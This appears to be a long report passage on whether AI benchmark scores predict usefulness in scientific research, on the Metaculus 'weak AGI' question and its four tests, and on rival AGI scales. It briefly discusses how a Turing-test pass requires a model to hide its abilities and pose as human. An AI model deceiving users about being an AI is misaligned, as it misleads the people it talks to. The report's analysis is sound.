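Models that did well on the questions usually did well on the related project too, but there were exceptions. One project was to search 1.37 million metal compounds for the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. All the models were bad at questions about such compounds, but three of them found the best one within 100 suggestions. A simulation calculated the compounds' properties, so the models only had to guess which changes were likely to help.

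The opposite happened in retrosynthesis. The models had learned the individual reactions but often failed to combine them into a valid multi-step route, and none of them beat older specialised software. This may be partly because errors compound. If each step has an 85% chance of being valid, a six-step route has only a 38% chance. GPT-4o, the oldest language model in the comparison, did best on this project, mainly because it wrote fewer impossible molecules than its successors.

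Answering questions well was therefore only weakly linked to carrying out projects well, and eight projects are too few to say how weak the link is. The experiments ran on computers, and Song and colleagues used only one search method. A different method might have changed which models did best.

The models tested are also more than a year old. Newer ones would almost certainly score higher on the questions, and probably on most of the projects. But the questions would not necessarily predict performance on the projects any better, because a model can learn every reaction in a textbook and still propose a synthesis route that fails partway through.

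The study also found that the leading models made similar mistakes. On four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a type of porous material, models from four companies all gave the same wrong answer. Checking one model's answer against another's is therefore a weaker check than it seems, as Schwartz also found.

### Scores compare models better than they measure gains

Some evidence suggests that general scores do track research ability across generations of models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models with a higher index were also more efficient on TasteVal, and that the two lines they fitted explained 95% of the variation. This close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because newer models are better at almost everything and almost any two measures of AI ability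 will therefore rise together.

The relationship also changed. Before December 2025, efficiency on TasteVal doubled with every 15.7 points on the index. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6 points, so a 15.7-point rise now corresponds to a more than tenfold increase in efficiency. Predictions based on the old relationship would have greatly underestimated how good the 2026 models would be at choosing experiments.

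A model can also rank highly without being good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how six models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which is mostly research on trends in AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. They could still be useful to its staff, because a model can save an employee time without meeting that standard.

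High scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also may not translate into usefulness in research. GPT-5.2 solved 40.3% of the problems in the first three tiers. About six months later, Claude Fable 5 solved 87%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Yet in August 2026 Pixton still doubted that the models sped up his research by more than about 15%. He is only one mathematician, but this benchmark should be most relevant to users like him.

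### Why a high score may not carry over

The simplest reason benchmark scores can fail to predict usefulness is saturation. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by one percentage point, or about two of the 198 questions. Some of the questions both models miss may have wrong official answers. R&D World reports that Anthropic considers the test saturated and plans to stop publishing results on it.

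One model can also get very different scores on the same test. Claude Fable 5's safeguards make it refuse many biology and chemistry questions, but developers can have an older model answer them instead. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with this backup and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The lower score would be more realistic for a virologist whose questions keep triggering the safeguards.

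Scores on harder tests now go out of date within months. When Terminal-Bench-Science came out in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 30%, having solved 63 of its 210 attempts, with three attempts at each task. Fable 5.1 then reached 52.6%, according to Anthropic figures reported by the software company Vellum. By November Mythos 5.2 had reached 74.6%, so the August result that agents fail at most research workflows no longer held.

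Leaked answers can raise a model's score without making it more capable. Suppose a model saw 20% of a test's questions and answers during training and can work out half of the others. It will score 60%, but it has only a 50% chance of answering a scientist's new question correctly. Humanity's Last Exam is public, so its questions can easily end up in training data, and an agent with a web browser might find the answers during the test. OpenAI tested models on FrontierScience without browsing. TasteVal's tasks are secret, which protects against leaks but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are any good.

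Most benchmarks also consist of problems that somebody has already stated clearly. First Proof, a set of research problems in mathematics, is a demanding example. Anthropic (2026) reports that the mathematicians behind it stressed that most modern research is about working out what the question is. The ecologist with the disappearing trout has to do much of the thinking before the question is precise enough for a benchmark.

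Automatic grading skews benchmarks towards tasks with answers that software can recognise. It also introduces errors when the grader is a language model. On FrontierScience's research set, GPT-5 graded the answers and also tied for first place. It may have given higher marks to reasoning that resembled its own. But it gave only about 19% to GPT-5.1, which is more closely related to it than any competitor's model, so this bias can't fully explain the scores.

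Even a perfectly graded benchmark doesn't measure how hard wrong answers are to notice, which matters to a scientist who has to check them. Suppose one model writes correct analysis code 90% of the time, and its faulty code always crashes, which loses her ten minutes. Another writes correct code 95% of the time, but its faulty code runs with no visible error, and each mistake loses her two working days, or 960 minutes. She loses an average of one minute per script with the first model and 48 minutes with the second, so she would be better off with the first even though the second would score higher on a benchmark.

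Checking also takes longer when a model is inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and closely related questions. Most of the mistakes involved images, so the figures don't apply directly to statistics or chemistry. But if each step of a 20-step analysis were 97% reliable and errors were independent, the whole analysis would be free of errors only about 54% of the time. The scientist would have to check all 20 steps, because she wouldn't know where any errors were.

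### What study would settle the question?

To find out how well scores predict usefulness, researchers would need to measure how much several models with different scores help scientists. They could collect hundreds of tasks from scientists in many fields and randomly assign each task to be done without AI, with a weaker model or with a stronger one. Experts who didn't know which model, if any, had helped would judge the results. Researchers would also count the time spent checking and the time lost to mistakes discovered months later.

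The researchers could then see whether the models with higher scores saved more time or produced better results, and whether models help most with the kinds of task on which they score best. The two answers might differ. A new model could beat an old one at everything and still save a mathematician little time on programming if she spends only an hour a week on it.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose a typical task takes ten hours and about two-thirds of tasks take between 5.5 and 18. Researchers would need roughly 320 tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that saves 30% of the time from one that saves 20%. A third group working without AI would bring the total to almost 1,000 tasks, more than METR collected in its second trial with software developers. Comparing the gains in different sciences would require several times as many.

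Existing studies use parts of this design. The trial at an Indian IT company compared weaker and stronger models, but only on programming tasks. Nadgir and colleagues timed people on a real research task, but with only five participants and one agent. Song and colleagues compared scores on questions with results on projects, but no scientists took part in the projects, so the study could not measure uplift.

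Developers would probably replace the models before a study of this size was finished, so its estimate of how much time each model saves would be out of date. Its estimate of how well benchmark scores predict those savings might last longer, but the relationship between Epoch AI's index and TasteVal has changed, which is a reason to repeat the study with each new generation of models.

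## What does the forecasting question on "weak AGI" require, and has it been met?

The Metaculus question on weak AGI requires a system to pass four benchmark tests. In mid-2026 the question was still open, so no system had officially qualified. Current models can probably do most of what the tests measure, but the published results don't cover some of the question's conditions, and one condition may disqualify nearly every model trained on web data.

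### One system, four tests

The first version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, set these thresholds:

| Test | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Language puzzles | Get at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas |
| School mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students on a full SAT mathematics section from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
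| Atari game | Learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play |

The system also has to be unified, so a chatbot joined to a separate game-playing program wouldn't qualify. A unified system should be able to explain how it solved an SAT problem, for instance, or name the objects on the screen while it plays. No system came close to this in 2020. DeepMind's Agent57, from that year, outscored typical human players at 57 Atari games, but it couldn't hold a conversation, and it could excel at only one game at a time, according to Superinteressante's *Inteligência artificial aprende a jogar 57 jogos de Atari melhor que humanos*.

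Today's general models handle text, images and computer tools together, which makes this condition much easier to meet. But agents that write programs make it harder to judge whether the condition has been met. Four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon beat Minecraft in 27 hours by writing 2,783 short programs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. If a model wrote a program that taught itself Montezuma's Revenge, the model could describe what happened, but the program would have done the learning. The question's wording leaves open whether that would count.

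A public demonstration would settle the question, and so would a confident and credible statement by the developers that their existing system can pass. The answer would be the date when somebody first publicly described the system and what it can do. If experts decided in 2028 that a model first described in 2026 had qualified, the answer would be the 2026 date.

### Passing for a person

The conversation test is the least precise of the four. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. The judge might ask both what they had for breakfast, then follow up on their answers.

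The Loebner Prize was a regular contest of this kind. Its organisers gave a bronze medal each time to the most human-like program and reserved a silver medal for one that judges couldn't distinguish from a person in typed conversation. The contest stopped after 2019, before anyone had won the silver, so developers no longer have an official test to enter.

In a 2025 essay that lennxa quotes in *On Jagged AGI*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote that a new paper had shown AI passing the Turing test. In one experiment from that spring, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a human character, judges took it for the person 73% of the time. Random guessing would have produced 50%, so the model seemed human to them more often than the real people did.

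*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) nevertheless calls this the hardest of the four tests, because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who suspects a machine can change her questions, whereas SAT questions are fixed. She could ask for the product of two seven-digit numbers. Most people would need several minutes or refuse, so an immediate correct answer would show that she was talking to a machine. To pass, a model has to hide such abilities and appear human, but developers normally train their products to tell users that they are AI.

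The word "reliably" is open to interpretation because the question doesn't specify how long the conversation lasts, how many judges there are or how much they know about language models. Results like GPT-4.5's would be enough on a generous reading. A strict reading might require expert judges, half an hour of conversation and a reward for catching the machine, and it's much less clear that any current model would pass that test. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts will decide.

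### Pronouns and school mathematics

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun whose meaning depends on one other word. In "The microscope doesn't fit in the box because it is too big", "it" means the microscope. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the box. People hardly notice the ambiguity because they know how boxes work, and computer scientists hoped that a program would need similar knowledge to get such sentences right.

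PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think* reports that GPT-4 scored 94.4% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which is above the threshold. PauseAI is a campaign group, and the challenge is a small, old set of sentences that had been on the web for years. Metaculus requires a robust version and gives WinoGrande as an example. WinoGrande is much larger, and its makers filtered out sentences that a program could solve from word associations alone. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it, slightly below the threshold. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and it would be very surprising if models that prove open conjectures couldn't score three points higher.

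The SAT is an exam that American students take when they apply to college. A typical question might be how long a customer kept a rented bicycle if the shop charges $8 plus $3 an hour and the customer paid $26 (six hours). Other questions include a graph, which the system has to read from the page. In 2016, the 75th percentile was a score of 600 out of 800.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 on the SAT's math section, but it supplied the questions as text and added pictures only where they were needed to find the answer. Newer models routinely read whole pages from images. Claude Fable 5 got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so current models clearly know enough mathematics for the SAT.

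The limit on training data is a bigger problem. It made sense in 2020 to stop developers from drilling a system on the exam. But the exam's publisher puts complete practice tests online, so a model trained on a large part of the web has very probably seen more than ten of them. Outsiders usually can't check, because developers seldom publish enough detail about their training data. Writing a new exam wouldn't solve this, because the limit applies to what the model was trained on.

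Read strictly, the condition would require a developer to filter SAT exams out of the training data and train a new model, at enormous cost, to prove what people already believe. The judges might instead accept evidence that the model hadn't memorised the particular exam, which would fit the condition's purpose but not its wording.

### The last test on Mollick's list

According to Blockchain News, Mollick posted on 14 February 2026 that models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had already met several of the criteria and that only a classic Atari game remained. He is roughly right about what the models can do, but he applies the rules too leniently, because he interprets the conversation test generously and overlooks the limit on SAT exams.

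The game is Montezuma's Revenge, from 1984. The player guides an explorer through a pyramid of rooms, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding traps. In the first room, the explorer has to get past a rolling skull to reach a key, and one badly timed jump kills him. A program that presses buttons at random almost never gets the key, so it rarely earns any points to learn from. This made the game a famous problem for reinforcement learning, which depends on rewards.

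It also takes planning. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that to finish the first level, a player has to collect three of the four keys and save two of them until the third-to-last room. The shortest route passes through only 15 of the 24 rooms, so neither a high score, including Agent57's in 2020, nor a completed level shows that a system has explored them all.

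Specialised programs can find all 24 rooms, though usually not fast enough. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that Go-Explore, a program designed for games with rare rewards, reached the last room in 62% of its runs. The median successful run took 42 million frames. The game shows 60 frames a second, so that is at least 194 hours of play, nearly twice the limit. Nearly all of that time went on the later rooms, since Go-Explore found its fifth room after about 1 million frames, or less than five hours. In its original form it also saved promising positions and jumped back to them, which the standard controls don't allow. It can't read a sentence or solve an equation, so it would fail the other three tests.

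### General models that play other games

General models have done well at several games, but under easier conditions than Metaculus sets. GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms, in about 24 hours in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the game stayed paused while the model computed its next move. The model received data about its character's position as well as screenshots, whereas Metaculus allows only what appears on the screen. The enthusiast who ran the experiment said nobody should treat it as a benchmark.

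Other systems have played without images. The Minecraft agents received the locations of blocks and creatures as text from a software library, and they died 605 times. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, GPT-6 Astra completed the starting area for one kind of character in 40 minutes by reading the messages between the game and its server. It took its quest locations from the server's files. These are impressive pieces of programming, but playing from a list of coordinates doesn't show that a system can learn a game by looking at it.

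A game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) is closer in content to Montezuma's Revenge. Players explore a dungeon several times and have to remember its rooms, keys, hazards and treasures to find a better escape route. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, equalled the best human player's top score in every trial. It needed between two and three attempts on average, while the human needed five. So a language model can learn the layout of a dungeon quickly from its own mistakes, but this result doesn't show whether it can also time a jump over a skull, as Montezuma's Revenge requires.

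### ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence on learning an unfamiliar game comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It places a system in a small game without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. For example, one button might slide a shape to the left on a grid of coloured squares, and the goal might be to cover a matching outline with that shape. People can solve essentially all of these games. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, so a system that tries everything at random scores poorly.

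GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 and used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. That test used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, which kept the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, the same model could carry forward only the notes it saved, and it scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted set-up seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because a person playing Montezuma's Revenge remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

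According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI because its puzzles are closed and always respond the same way. The score also can't replace the Atari test. Nothing in ARC-AGI-3 moves between the model's actions, so it doesn't test timing. Its levels are separate puzzles, whereas a player in Montezuma's Revenge has to remember a door several rooms back and keep a key for it.

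The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge may be easier than the ARC-AGI-3 games in one respect, because people have been publishing maps and walkthroughs of it for decades. ARC-AGI-3's designers made up new games so that no model could have read about them. Metaculus limits what a system may have seen of the SAT but sets no such limit for Montezuma's Revenge. A model that remembers a walkthrough would still need to recognise the rooms and control the explorer, but it wouldn't have to discover where the keys are.

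### How the forecast has moved

In early 2020, forecasters' median date for weak AGI, the date by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, was 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median later moved earlier, to October 2042 and then, within about a year, to January 2026.

By January 2026, the median had already moved to a later date. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) showed a median of 17 October 2027 in late October 2025. In the spring of 2026, the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028. The expected date was about two years away both times, although the models had become much more capable in between. According to Blockchain News, Mollick pointed out in March 2026 that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had just before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

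The median then moved forward again, to 3 September 2027. By then about 1,800 people had made forecasts on Metaculus. Their combined forecast gave a 25% chance that the date would fall before 23 September 2026 and a 25% chance that it would fall after 1 November 2029.

### Missing ability or missing tests?

A late date could mean that the systems still lack some of the required abilities, or that they have them but nobody has formally tested them. For the puzzles and the school mathematics, the second explanation is by far the better one. Developers gain nothing by announcing that their best model can solve SAT problems, and WinoGrande scores no longer distinguish good models from one another.

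The game requirement is harder to judge. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a tester's account of an early OpenAI agent that controls a computer by viewing the screen, considers the Metaculus question settled in spirit since 2020. But the tester found that the agent had trouble with spatial relationships. Models have improved a lot since then, yet two of the three big game results from 2026 did not use images, and the third added position data to them. People may have chosen these methods because they are cheaper, or because models still misread images. Images also caused most of the mistakes that Kelly and colleagues found.

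Cost is probably not the obstacle. The Portal run used about $571 of computing, and a recording without the pauses lasts about two hours. At that rate, 100 hours of play would cost around $28,500, close to the cost of the standard ARC-AGI-3 run. A model that knew the map might need only a few hours. The Metaculus question refers to "the equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests that pausing the game while the model thinks would be acceptable. Someone with a copy of the game and access to a good model could run the test within days.

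Forecasters don't seem to have seen learning Montezuma's Revenge as the main obstacle to weak AGI. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about learning the game in under 30 minutes, a two-hundredth of the time the weak AGI question allows. Even so, by November 2025 the median answer was 29 April 2026, almost 18 months before the median for weak AGI. This is weak evidence, because only 62 people had made forecasts and a specialised program might be enough for that question. It fits the idea that people expected delays from the conversation test, the requirement for a unified system, or the process of settling the question.

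That process can be slow. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* reports that the person who wrote many of the site's AI questions planned to settle up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but hadn't done so eighteen months later. The weak AGI question isn't overdue, since it can stay open until 2200, but somebody still has to decide that a system qualifies.

Most of the delay therefore probably comes from the rules and from a lack of interest in running the tests, though it is still unclear whether models could meet the game requirement or pass a strict conversation test. The delay also affects the forecast of 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligent AI. If models had the required abilities in 2026 but nobody demonstrated them until 2028, the measured gap could be two years too short, unless the judges backdated the answer.

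### None of the tests involves research

Passing all four tests would be weak evidence that a system is useful in research, since the SAT stops at school mathematics and Winograd schemas require only everyday knowledge. The conversation test can even reward a model for hiding knowledge that a chemist would want it to use, because a judge would suspect that a stranger who could answer any question about chemistry was a machine.

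Failing the tests doesn't show that a model is useless to scientists either. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in May 2026, when no system had officially reached weak AGI. A mathematician deciding whether to use that model for geometry would not have needed to know how well it plays Atari games.

The game comes closest to research, because the player explores without instructions and is seldom rewarded. But a player who dies can start again within seconds with every room unchanged, while the ecologist with the disappearing trout can't repeat a summer under the same conditions. No one has defined progress for her either, whereas the game's designers defined it in 1984 by giving points for keys and jewels.

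## What other stages on the way to AGI have been proposed?

Whether a current language model counts as AGI depends heavily on the scheme. Models had reached AGI by early 2026 under the most generous scheme, while the strictest also requires a system to control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. The schemes differ mainly in which people they compare a system with and which tasks they include, and most give scientific research a small part or none.

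### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2024) rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do that well).

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
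| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A program that translates Finnish into English is therefore compared with people who know both languages, because even a bad program could outperform almost everyone else.

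A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of the time to be Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. Their overall rating was therefore Emerging AGI. AlphaFold reached the top performance level because it predicts protein shapes better than any scientist, but it counts as narrow since it does nothing else.

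Morris and colleagues didn't list the tasks for this rule or say what proportion a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high but not 100%. So if a model matches the median professional on 80 of 100 tasks, one rater could call it Competent AGI and another could call it Emerging. They hoped for a benchmark that testers would keep adding tasks to, and wanted it to include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They didn't require physical skills.

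A separate scale for autonomy runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully independent agent. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a hospital could use a very capable model only to correct the grammar in its reports.

On this second scale, science is the example of AI as an expert, where the system leads and a person guides it or does some of the subtasks. Morris and colleagues mention protein folding, but this level seems too high for AlphaFold. A biologist chooses the protein, asks for its shape and decides what to do with the answer, which is closer to using AI as a consultant. Schwartz's physics paper fits the expert level better, because Claude did the calculations and he gave guidance and corrections.

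The performance scale has no separate requirement for research. Research is presumably one of the cognitive tasks it covers, but a system only has to do well on most of them. A Competent AGI could therefore match the median lawyer, accountant and translator and still be worse at research than most scientists.

### A score built from ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give each system a score instead of a level. They define AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts mental abilities into broad groups. The theory comes from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, in which psychologists have studied for more than a century which of people's test results rise and fall together.

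The definition has ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI. Each ability is divided into smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. A typical adaptation test asks people to sort cards by a rule that nobody tells them, and they have to discover it from hearing "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0, or 7 points for reasoning. The total is the sum of all ten scores:

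| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

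GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A user could test this ability by asking the model to summarize a novel she showed it yesterday, or to format a balance sheet by the standard they discussed earlier in the week. A system that failed only at this would still score 90, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores, not just the total.

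Developers partly make up for this weakness by letting a model read a large amount of text at once, so that it can reread a project's history instead of remembering it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails when the work lasts weeks. For example, a doctoral student who told the model in March why she had excluded three mice from her analysis would have to explain it again in June or keep notes for the model to read.

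Tests designed for people may not work for machines. A person who does well on one mental test usually does well on others, so a short test reveals a lot about her. The same isn't true of programs. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that beat the average person on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many abilities separately and by telling evaluators to reword questions or use new ones.

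*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI, notes that the scorer still has to make several decisions that affect the result, including how to adapt the human tests, how to weight the abilities and what memory aids to allow. It adds that the definition doesn't settle whether a system may depend on a person to prompt it. On one reading, a model that answers any question but never acts unprompted could get full marks.

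Hendrycks and colleagues designed the scheme so that anyone can score a newer model, but their website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?* (early 2026), Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better when running as an agent, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

Research isn't one of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list. They include science only as general knowledge, with questions such as what shape a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule has, and deliberately exclude specialised professional know-how. They use a separate name, "Recursive AI", for a system that can do all of AI research and development without human input. They think such a system could arrive before or after AGI.

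### What if strengths can't make up for weaknesses?

Adding up the scores allows a system to compensate for a weak ability with a strong one. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that abilities depend on each other, so a very weak one should pull down the whole score. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, each average is

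Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores count for more. Suppose a system scores 100% on one ability and 25% on another. Its ordinary average is 62.5%. At p = 0, where the formula becomes the square root of the product of the two scores, the average is 50%. At p = −1 it is 40%. If the second score were zero, the ordinary average would be 50%, and the averages at p = 0 and p = −1 would both be zero.

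Fourati's final measure is the mean of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (GPT-5's ordinary average in his data is 58%, one point higher than in the table above.)

He also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in memory storage, where its score rises from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, but the score at p = 0 would rise from 16% to about 55%. This fits the idea that fixing the worst weakness helps most.

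However, the 16% depends partly on an arbitrary choice in the method. With one ability at zero, the score at p = 0 should be zero too. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and a number a million times smaller would have given 4% instead of 16%. The choice also affects the final measure, so the 24% is less exact than it looks.

Fourati argues that his measure is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support because forecasters on Metaculus expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be about 96.5%, and a model could reach that score without remembering anything from one day to the next.

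### Metaculus' stricter question

In August 2020, seven months after the question on weak AGI, the forecasting site opened a harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It also requires one unified system to pass four tests. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the first three:

- **Conversation:** pass for a person during a two-hour chat that can include text, images and audio. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and expose the machine.
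- **Robotics:** assemble a detailed model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, when given a suitable robot body and instructions written for people.
- **Knowledge:** average at least 90% on a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to college physics.

The fourth is to solve, on the first attempt, at least 90% of a set of programming problems as hard as those in job interviews.

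The last two tests are now easy. Models passed 90% on the knowledge questions in 2024, and models that write most of their developers' code should be able to solve interview problems. The first two tests are much harder than anything in the weak AGI question. GPT-4.5 fooled most judges in five minutes of casual conversation, but that gives a judge little time to set traps. In two hours, a judge could ask the other party to hum a tune, describe a photograph and then return to something from the first ten minutes.

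None of the tests involves discovering anything. The model car test may be the most relevant one for a biologist, because a robot that could fit tiny engine parts together from written instructions might also be able to follow a laboratory protocol. A theoretical physicist would have no use for that skill in an assistant.

In early 2025, the median forecast for this question was April 2030. In March 2026 it was September 2032, and later that year it was 8 November 2030. The last forecast gave a 25% chance of a date before late March 2028 and a 25% chance of one after October 2036. The robot may explain some of the spread, because forecasters have to predict progress in two different technologies.

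### OpenAI's levels and deadlines

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That work includes research, but also accountancy, sales and thousands of other jobs. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject financial measures because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

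In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale with five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools.
3. Agents, which can spend several days acting for a user.
4. Innovators, which can help to invent things.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

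OpenAI thought at the time that its models were on the first level and close to the second. Level 4 is the first to involve research. But the levels describe kinds of activity, with little detail on how well or how widely a system has to perform them. A model that invents new constructions in geometry might be an innovator in that field but an unreliable agent when asked to organise a conference.

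OpenAI's dated goals are easier to check. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first goal.

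OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

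Such figures show heavy use, but they don't measure how much work gets done. If three agents spent a day failing to fix the same bug, they would add three days to the total. The success rates are more informative, and they generally rose between January and July. But a language model classified which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain result. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one intervention from a researcher.

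That still fits the definition, since interns need supervision too. The agents may also have replaced some human help, since fewer researchers posted in one of the main internal channels for technical support and one team stopped holding advice sessions. In July, two months before the announcement, OpenAI's Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. So the claim is plausible, although all the evidence for it comes from OpenAI, which set the goal, chose the definition and took the measurements.

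The AI researcher planned for 2028 would be a bigger step because it could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). At OpenAI, people still decide which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. Specialists in other fields also found the models worst at choosing questions.

OpenAI's two goals emphasize research more than the other schemes do. But they cover only AI research, so a system that met the 2028 goal might still be little help to an ecologist.

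### Minimal AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the researchers behind Levels of AGI, also uses a simpler scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

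Minimal AGI is the closest of these stages to weak AGI, since both set a standard that ordinary people can meet. But weak AGI requires a system to pass four specific tests, while minimal AGI requires it to do all the usual cognitive tasks. Both are easier in one way than Competent AGI, which compares a system with skilled adults.

In mathematics, AI made an important discovery before it mastered everyday tasks, even though research belongs only to full AGI on this scale. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, when models still had trouble with things most adults can do. Todd had listed some of these a few months earlier, including managing a contractor who is redecorating a bathroom, running a vending machine while a customer tries to cheat you, and learning from more than about a week of experience.

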